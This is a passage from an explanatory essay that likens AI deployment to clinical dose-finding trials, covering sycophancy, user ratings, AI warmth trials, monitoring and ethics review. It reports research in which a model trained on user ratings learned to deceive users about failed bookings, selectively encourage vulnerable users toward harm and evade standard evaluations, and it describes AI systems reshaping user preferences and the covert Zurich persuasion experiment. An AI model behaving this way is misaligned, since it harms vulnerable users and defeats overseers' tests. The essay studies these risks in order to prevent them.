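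A trial's safety committee reviews side effects before the dose goes up and can refuse an increase however well patients say they feel, whereas OpenAI's testers could only advise. The testers also had no agreed list of harms and no threshold for stopping, so they had to weigh a general unease against favourable figures. A veto would have helped, but a committee with a veto can still approve an unsafe dose if nobody has measured the relevant harm.

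OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, consider trials with volunteers, and announce each update with its known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should catch flattery that users tire of, but not flattery they still enjoy.

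### Training a model on simulated ratings

An experiment from the previous year shows what can happen when ratings alone drive training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all their tests. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the model and rated its responses. Training then made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Because the users were simulated, real people might have rated the responses differently.

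The experiment covered four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed without the user seeing the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were undecided about a harmful act, it learned to leave out the risks.
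- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy situation more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward it. Their descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful acts by these users while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. The result also held when these users were not described as gullible.

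Some invented figures show why training favours this. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10 percent and 90 percent. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, average approval is

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 20 = 78.8 percent
- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 11.6 percent
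- harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 90 = 80.2 percent.

A model that cannot tell vulnerable users from the others scores highest by giving everyone good advice. Once it can tell them apart, harming the vulnerable users raises its score without lowering its score with the others.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in standard safety data, up to 75 percent of the training material, but this reduced the harmful behaviour very little. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

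Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still harmed users in the therapy task.

Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But real users may reveal their vulnerability less clearly than the simulated users did, and OpenAI used ratings alongside other reward signals. The experiment therefore shows a danger of training on ratings, but it doesn't establish that the April update targeted particular users.

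### Whether memory makes a model more sycophantic

A model needs information about its users to treat vulnerable ones differently, and a memory of past conversations can provide it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. Researchers have since tested whether memory increases sycophancy.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students to test whether models that knew a student's history became less willing to say that someone seeking personal advice was in the wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gave 14 models profiles of invented users and counted only unwarranted agreement. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested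 commercial memory systems, which save short notes from earlier chats. In these chats, an invented user had expressed a mistaken belief about the question the model later had to answer. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored how well models resisted false claims with and without memory of long dialogues.

| Test | Models | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, profiles from real use | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini | Sycophancy up 45%, 33% and 16% |
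| Same test | Llama 4 Scout, GPT 5.1 | No significant change |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, invented profiles | 14 models | Unwarranted agreement up 7.0 percentage points on average (range 0.3 to 21.4) |
| Bensal and colleagues, moral questions | GPT-5.2 | Switched to the user's wrong answer in 18 to 41% of cases, against 6% with the full chat |
| Same test, science questions | GPT-5.2 | 3 to 4%, against 1% |
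| Hu and colleagues, false factual claims | GPT-4o-mini | Resistance score down from 81 to between 38 and 44 out of 100 |

The 41 percent figure is close to a worst case, because the notes contained a mistake about the question the model had to answer. Most of a real user's history has nothing to do with the next question. That may be partly why Jain and colleagues found no significant change in GPT 5.1, although they also used a different model version and a different test.

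How a system stores memories also matters. GPT-5.2 did much better with the full chat than with notes from it, and Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the note-taking, which can keep the user's belief but lose the assistant's correction. When the user had admitted the mistake in the chat, one system's rate on moral questions fell from 42 to 7 percent. Accurate memories also helped models correct their own wrong answers. Designers should save corrections along with beliefs, and consider leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest.

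One model version can therefore be a different dose for each user. A test on new accounts could miss how that version affects someone whose profile has been growing for a year.

### How users rate harmful conversations

Real conversations offer some evidence that ratings hide harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) posed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of distortion generally rose with vulnerability.

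The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, ratings were far below average. Users can give a low rating when they recognise a harm, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful to the assistant.

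The study doesn't show that users prefer harmful answers to good ones. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. The classifiers also made mistakes.

Other data suggest that the preference for agreement is weak overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was appropriate. The results for invalid moral or interpersonal claims matter more for personal advice. When users made such claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers in their own chats, but −2.3 points in a collection from recruited annotators in five countries. The collections differ in other ways too, but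 people may judge flattery less well when it concerns their own quarrels.

Careful feedback may not provide much protection either. Sharma and colleagues used a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response did not clearly change the share of responses that encouraged users to give up their own judgement.

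### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI trained its next major model, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. This was a clear improvement on April's A/B test, which had measured only what users liked and how they used the model.

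But training on a score makes it less reliable as a safety check, because the model may learn to satisfy the scorer in ways that don't help users. Williams and colleagues' safety data had that effect. The score also measures only the model's responses, not their effects on the people who read them.

A low sycophancy score also left other harms unmeasured. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations with people who might be delusional or manic. The version in use in August gave acceptable answers in 51 percent of the reliance tests and 27 percent of the mental health tests. An October version scored 98 and 93 percent. OpenAI chose cases that its models had handled badly, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

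Checks on particular groups came even later. OpenAI first published separate evaluations for users under 18 in August 2026. Two months later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media said its own testing had found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that OpenAI made it warmer in response and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

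### A harm measure that earns no reward

OpenAI launched the April update without a measure of harm that was chosen in advance and kept out of training. A company could create one by reserving some test conversations for clinicians to grade and never training on the grades. It could also ask consenting users about their decisions and relationships weeks later, since sycophantic AI can affect people gradually. People whose pay doesn't depend on growth should be able to stop a launch if the results are bad.

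The company also needs separate results for vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random A/B test of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If an update harmed all seven and nobody else, the overall harm rate would be 0.07 percent, far below any target toxicity rate in a cancer trial.

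A company of OpenAI's size could test enough of these users, but doing so may not be ethical. With a flat prior and the 25 percent overdose cap, it would need to observe 1,385 members of the group without harm to meet a harm limit of 0.1 percent. Finding that many would take about two million randomly chosen users, and the test would expose the people most at risk. The company should start with simulated users and have clinicians review prepared conversations. If those checks go well, it should try the update on vulnerable people only with consent and close monitoring, which ordinary A/B tests seldom provide.

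Some vulnerable people will show no sign of being vulnerable. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, many times OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show visible signs. The company should therefore also examine the worst outcomes among all users.

Ratings are still useful for choosing among behaviours that have passed these checks. If a user gives short answers a thumbs-up, an assistant can safely write more of them. But it should not treat a thumbs-up for praising the user or taking their side in a quarrel as permission to go further.

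## Randomised trials that gave users different strengths of AI warmth

OpenAI's test of the April update recorded what people liked over a short period. Three randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 followed people for five days to four weeks and also measured attachment, wellbeing and attitudes to other people. The largest varied the model's warmth, much as a drug trial varies a dose. On average, people liked a moderately warm model best and grew most attached to it, but four weeks of warmth had no discernible benefit for their health. The results cast doubt on the assumption in most dose-finding designs that harm rises with the dose. They also suggest that using an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to learn.

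### Five strengths of one trait

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and confides in the user. They controlled it with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained one extra list, the vector, on pairs of warm and cold responses, so that adding it makes warm responses more likely and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely:

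new activations = old activations + λ × vector.

The trials used Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths of warmth (λ): −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (the warmest). At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can counteract them by asking for a different tone. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Participants therefore couldn't easily change their own dose. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ. The researchers left out strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 because they damaged the model's other abilities more than the strengths they kept.

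The main trials enrolled 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Each trial randomly assigned people to a strength of warmth, to discussing personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 400 people used each strength in the longer trial.

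### Less liking, more attachment

Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, they found the warm models (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about eleven more sessions. Averaged over the month, participants found warm and cold models equally helpful.

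Attachment grew over the same weeks. The main measure was separation distress, or how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm models and rose by about 2 points a week overall, slightly faster at the warmer strengths. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Yet they felt less understood by the model over time, especially if it was warm. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades while attachment deepens in healthy human relationships, but those relationships bring lasting benefits.

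They found no such benefit here. Questionnaires before and after the month covered depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. Warm models slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

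The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that this difference arose because the policy debates helped, rather than because the personal conversations did harm. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

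Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals, and found that 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when people who had personal conversations with warm models were compared with people who had policy debates with cold ones. These results are a reason to look for dependence, but the 23 percent is a poor estimate of how common it is. The classification counts only the direction of each trend, however slight, and it measures wanting by separation distress, which rose for 68 percent of participants and was probably inflated by the approaching end of the study.

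### Separating the effects of use, memory and flattery

Repeated use can change people whatever setting they are given. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot over time, rated it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Neither kind of personalisation clearly changed these trends.

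After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The number of personal details people disclosed then grew fastest in the memory group, although its members didn't report sharing more than the others. These two results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the many outcomes tested. People whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile ended the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation, and this result held after such a correction.

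Akbulut and colleagues attribute the trends shared by all groups to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but every group used a chatbot. Five days of thinking about their relationships and answering surveys might have changed participants in some of the same ways even without a chatbot.

In a three-week trial of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without AI. Those with a chatbot had up to twelve conversations, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. The main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, which separates the effect of sycophancy from the effect of using AI.

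People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The neutral group felt understood by people 0.56 points more than by the chatbot, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the fall in satisfaction. Flattery may therefore do some of its harm by making time with other people seem worse in comparison, and users would have little reason to blame the chatbot for this.

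### How the researchers protected participants

Ethics bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reviewed Kirk and colleagues' trials, and all participants gave informed consent. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but participants used it only for technical problems. They received educational material each week and, at the end, an explanation of the study and advice on relationships with AI. Ninety-three percent said they had enjoyed the study.

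These are sensible precautions against sudden distress, but they are much weaker against gradual attachment. A participant who is becoming dependent on a pleasant model has no particular moment to press a button, and enjoyment was a poor guide to harm in the April update. The longer trial's weekly questions about attachment were better suited to detecting this. They could have supported a stopping rule, such as ending a person's sessions if their separation distress rose by a fixed amount.

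The longer trial also gave about a fifth of its participants the warmest model from the first day, without the escalation that usually comes before randomisation in a cancer trial. The preliminary study had checked that the model was coherent and as warm as intended, and whether people liked it, but it could not have detected harms that take weeks to appear. Starting people at full strength was easier to justify with short, monitored conversations than it would be in a product people can use for as long as they like.

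Before their main trial, Google DeepMind's researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations to check that personalisation was working. They found that the model was escalating the emotional content in some conversations, so they changed its instructions for every group and tested the new version internally. Like the first cohort in a drug trial, the pilot limited how many people were exposed to the fault. It worked because the researchers read what the model wrote and could change its instructions, whereas OpenAI's testers had only been able to advise. After the main trial, the researchers told participants which group they had been in and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

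### Harm that does not simply rise with the dose

The 3+3 rule and its model-based alternatives assume that both toxicity and benefit rise with the dose. Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, checked both assumptions against 115 papers on cancer trials. The risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) did generally rise with dose, but they found very little evidence that tumours responded more often at higher doses. One drug they discuss, pembrolizumab, had very similar effects on survival at 2 and 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, with about 345 patients on each dose. Brock and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in toxicity may look steeper than it is, because researchers raise the dose when they see little toxicity and stop when they see a lot.

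Statisticians have responded mainly by changing the assumption about benefit. *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2018) allows for a benefit that rises and then falls. The design in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents* (2018) doesn't require benefit or toxicity to keep rising with dose, but toxicity never falls in its single-drug example. No one design suits every curve, according to simulations in *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (2024).

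With AI warmth, the assumption about harm is in doubt as well. Kirk and colleagues' measures followed several different patterns:

| Measure | Change as the model gets warmer |
|---|---|
| Engagement and liking | Peak at 0.5 |
| Attachment and wish for AI companionship in future | Peak at 0.5 |
| More negative feelings towards the AI after saying goodbye | 15.8% at −1, and 2.0 to 3.5% at other strengths |
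| Sycophancy in automated tests | Rises steadily, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5 |
| Belief that AI systems are conscious | Rises steadily |
| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference |

People liked the warmest model less than the moderate one, but this doesn't show whether it harmed them more or less. They may have found it irritating, which could even protect them if it led them to use it less. Attachment is not a harm by itself, but it becomes a concern when it grows without any benefit. The trial therefore didn't measure a single curve of harm against dose. The strength that looks worst is 0.5 for attachment, 1 for sycophancy and −1 for an unpleasant farewell.

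The lowest dose may not be the safest place for an assistant to start. Suppose designers treated the coldest model as the lowest dose and counted negative feelings after a goodbye as a DLT. With a true rate of 15.8 percent, the 3+3 rule would stop at that first setting about one time in five and reject every setting, even though all the warmer ones did better on this measure. This reaction is too mild to count as a DLT in practice, but a lonely user might have a more serious reaction to coldness.

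Stepping down after a harm can also make it worse. If a user who follows the average curve becomes too attached at a strength of 1, moving to 0.5 would increase attachment. Designers can still escalate over a range where the harm they are worried about rises with strength, such as from 0 to 0.5 for attachment. Outside that range, they should respond to a harm by returning to a setting that has already proved safe for that user, even if it isn't the next one down.

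The models on the market in 2025 were already within that range. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become warmer over time. The median 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28. A company that trained its next model on ratings of single conversations would probably push it towards 0.5, where first impressions are best and attachment is greatest.

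### When the treatment changes the answer

When an assistant learns from a user's preferences, its own behaviour may have produced them. Cancer drug trials that measure tumour shrinkage don't have this problem, because a tumour doesn't shrink just because the patient has come to like the drug. At the end of the longer trial, people given warm models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people given cold ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. If a company had offered a companionship feature at the end of the four weeks, some people would have accepted because of the model they had been using. The DeepMind participants also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI, whichever chatbot they had.

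Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why a system might learn to bring such changes about. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth 100. Suppose the system adds up the value of each step as Bob judges it at the time. Over three steps, the total is

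−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the system does best by converting him. It needs no intention to manipulate Bob, only a goal that counts his later approval in full.

The most obvious remedy is to take measurements before exposure. Kirk and colleagues asked about health and companionship beforehand, so they could detect a change. But a system that always followed the first answer would have a different fault, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If a user already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him even if he was about to start doubting them. Similarly, someone who has never used a warm assistant may sincerely reject one and later have good reasons to value it. The first answer is best used to show that a preference has changed, because it cannot establish which preference is right. Carroll and colleagues compared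 eight ways of deciding whether the earlier or later self's preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

An unexposed comparison group helps show whether the assistant caused the change. A company could keep a random group of consenting users on the old setting and compare their answers with those of users on the new setting over the same months. This can show the average effect but not the effect on a single user, who can't be on both settings at once. Switching one person between settings gives a fair comparison only if the effects of the first have worn off before the second begins.

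The company could also ask users again after a break from the assistant. All three trials took their final measurements from repeated users when the sessions ended, so they don't show whether the changes lasted. If a user's wish for companionship disappears after a month without the assistant, the company shouldn't have treated it as a settled preference. If the wish remains, it may be a considered view or a lasting effect of exposure, and the company can't tell which from the break alone. The user's reasons might help, since someone who says the assistant got them through a bereavement gives better evidence of a considered view than someone who only says they miss it.

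None of these checks is conclusive, so an assistant shouldn't take growing demand for a behaviour as permission to increase it. If someone asks for more warmth after months of warm conversations, the assistant could suggest a few days at a cooler setting before the user decides.

### One strength per person

Each participant in the longer trial used the same strength all month, so nobody knows how any of them would have reacted to a different one. The average rating can peak at a strength that is no user's favourite. Suppose half of users rate strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 at 70, 65 and 40, and the other half rate them at 40, 65 and 70. The averages are 55, 65 and 55, so 0.5 has the highest average even though half of users prefer 0 and the other half prefer 1.

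Average harms are just as hard to apply to one person. The sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lowered social satisfaction by 0.19 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, there is a 56 percent chance that a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one, only slightly above the 50 percent expected if the two chatbots had the same effect. The same average could come from everyone losing 0.19 points or from one user in ten losing 1.9 and the rest losing nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot's effects on their main outcomes were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. That makes these traits less likely to explain any differences between users, but it doesn't show that everyone reacted alike.

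Designers can still use these trials to decide where to start and what to watch. The default strength is a more cautious starting point than the strength people like best. Designers should give little weight to early enthusiasm for a warmer setting, since the warm models lost most of their advantage in engagement within four weeks. They have to find each user's limit from that user's own record, including how the user gets on with other people and how they feel when the assistant is unavailable.

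## Ethical review: Oralytics, the Zurich Reddit experiment and Utah's prescribing pilot

A company that would profit from a bolder assistant should not be the only judge of whether to try it on people. Medicine handles this conflict by letting people outside the research team refuse an experiment or stop it. Oralytics, a learning algorithm in a dental trial, went through the full process, which worked fairly well but missed some faults. Researchers in Zurich secretly experimented on Reddit users despite their ethics committee's reservations. Utah now lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments under supervision that loosens after 100 patients and again after 500, and both numbers are too small to reveal rare harms. Most US companies that test changes on their users need no outside approval.

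### The safeguards around a phase I trial

Whatever rule a phase I trial uses to choose doses, it also relies on five other safeguards:

- An ethics committee reviews the plan before anyone takes part. It weighs the risks against what the trial could achieve, and can refuse permission.
- Informed consent lets each person decide whether to accept those risks, and leave at any time.
- A protocol fixed in advance sets out the doses, endpoints and stopping rules, so that investigators can't quietly change them to suit the results.
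- A safety committee examines the results as they come in and can stop the trial. Members who don't work for the company have less reason to let it continue.
- Adverse-event reporting tells regulators about harms, so that they can warn other trials of the same drug.

Consent can't replace the ethics committee, because patients can rarely judge the risks of a new drug. Approval doesn't make a trial safe either. The Rennes trial harmed volunteers even though it had approval and complied with the rules of its time.

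### Oralytics: a learning algorithm inside a clinical trial

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. The university's ethics committee approved the protocol and the consent procedure. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on earlier brushing.

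The Oralytics algorithm learned from seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for sending more prompts to someone who had recently received many. This measure couldn't rise merely because people enjoyed the prompts, unlike the user approval that OpenAI relied on in April 2025. MiWaves, a sister trial that tried to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, took more of a risk. Its algorithm learned from how much participants used the app, on the assumption that using it more would lead them to use less cannabis.

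Every Oralytics decision was partly random. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, give the limits, which amount to

probability of a prompt = 0.2 + 0.6 × *s*,

where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the algorithm's confidence that a prompt will help. Someone for whom prompts seemed useless would therefore still get about 28 over the 140 decisions, and someone for whom they seemed ideal would get about 112. The researchers chose these limits so that they could later compare prompts with no prompts in every situation. The limits did not exist mainly to protect participants, and they would be dangerous for a more serious behaviour. An assistant with the same minimum would go on declining a user's invitations one time in five after learning that this upset them.

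### What the monitoring caught

Too many prompts could annoy participants until they ignored them or dropped out, and too few would do no good. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff checked the number of prompts each participant received every day. One serious warning applied to anyone who had received a prompt at all fourteen decisions in a week, or at none. That threshold was lax, because someone with an 80 percent chance of a prompt at each decision would reach it in only 4 percent of weeks, and thirteen prompts out of fourteen would not count. Staff never found a participant who had reached it.

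The researchers ranked other faults by urgency and had the software email them when it detected one. For each kind of fault, they also prepared a simple fallback procedure that took over automatically, and all of these fallbacks were used.

| When | What failed | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 November 2023 | The algorithm's server | 23 | Phones followed the last schedule they had saved |
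| 24–25 January 2024 | The algorithm's server | 24 | Same |
| Three days between October and February | Access to the algorithm's database | 1, 1 and 5 | Each prompt depended on a coin flip |
| Eight days in November and December | Data on app use | 1 each day | The algorithm did not learn from the affected data |

Without the saved schedules, about two dozen people would have had no prompts during each server failure. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* warns that faults in such systems can otherwise spread quickly and silently. The coin flip was a less cautious fallback. The system sent prompts at 34 percent of decisions for the 69 participants analysed in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so a 50 percent chance would usually raise the dose just when the algorithm had lost its information. This hardly matters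 for tooth-brushing prompts, but an assistant that loses its record of a user's limits should do less until it recovers it.

Early in the trial, staff noticed on their dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled, a fault the automatic checks had missed. The algorithm was working correctly, but another program had not waited long enough for the algorithm's responses and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed it the next working day. In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without telling the algorithm, which then gave one participant the treatment meant for another. With the same mistake, an assistant could apply one user's tolerance for bluntness to someone else.

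Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that monitoring these algorithms should supplement a safety committee's work. Oralytics supports this, because some of its faults lay outside the algorithm. Gullapalli and colleagues left ten people out of their analysis because a synchronisation problem had sent them messages outside their 70-day study period. The messages were harmless, but people consent to an experiment for a set period, and the researchers' own guidelines rank failing to notice that someone has finished among the most serious faults.

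### A protocol can preserve a mistake

To check whether the algorithm had really learned, Trella and colleagues reran the trial in simulations where prompts made no difference in a given situation, and measured how often apparent learning arose by chance. They concluded that the algorithm had correctly learned to send evening prompts to people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In another situation, a similar pattern was probably due to chance. The analysis doesn't show whether prompts improved brushing overall, which the researchers left to a separate analysis planned in advance.

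Learning about each person separately would not have helped. In simulations based on the trial, good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with one model for everyone and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. The 140 decisions per person provided too little data for personalisation to improve the results.

The prompts were also badly timed. In 48 percent of the 1,808 half-day periods that included both a prompt and brushing, the participant brushed before the prompt arrived. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the protocol kept those times fixed. Trella and colleagues report that prompts were scheduled for an hour before the usual time, but Gullapalli and colleagues report that they went out at that time. If Gullapalli and colleagues are right, almost half the prompts would have come too late even if participants had described their habits accurately, because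 people brush earlier than usual about as often as later.

The monitoring couldn't detect this as a fault because the software was doing what the protocol specified. Fixing a protocol in advance prevents investigators from adjusting a trial to get the answer they want, but it can keep a poor choice in place for ten months. The researchers corrected the choice in a new trial. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists that trial as enrolling 230 people from January 2026. The new trial adjusts the timing of prompts to each person's recent brushing and decides whether to send a prompt by a coin flip. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59 percent of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 49 percent of the times they had stated themselves.

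### Zurich: an experiment on people who did not know

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in real debates on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of comments at more than 1,700. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and nobody who replied to one knew they were part of an experiment.

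Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For other comments, a language model guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the reply was tailored to those guesses. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

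An ethics committee had reviewed the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. But this advice was "not legally binding", and the researchers broke the forum's rules. The forum's moderators said that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on general values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee never assessed the part of the experiment most like a personalised assistant.

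The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also argued their findings could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI. A person had checked each comment before it was posted.

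The defence has some force as a reason to conceal which comments came from an AI, since people who know they are talking to one may argue differently, and a manipulator would not ask for consent. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers for a debate in which some opponents might be AI systems, and told them afterwards which ones were. That would have been less realistic, but nobody would have confided in an invented assault survivor without having agreed to take part. Checking each comment also couldn't show the researchers how its readers would react.

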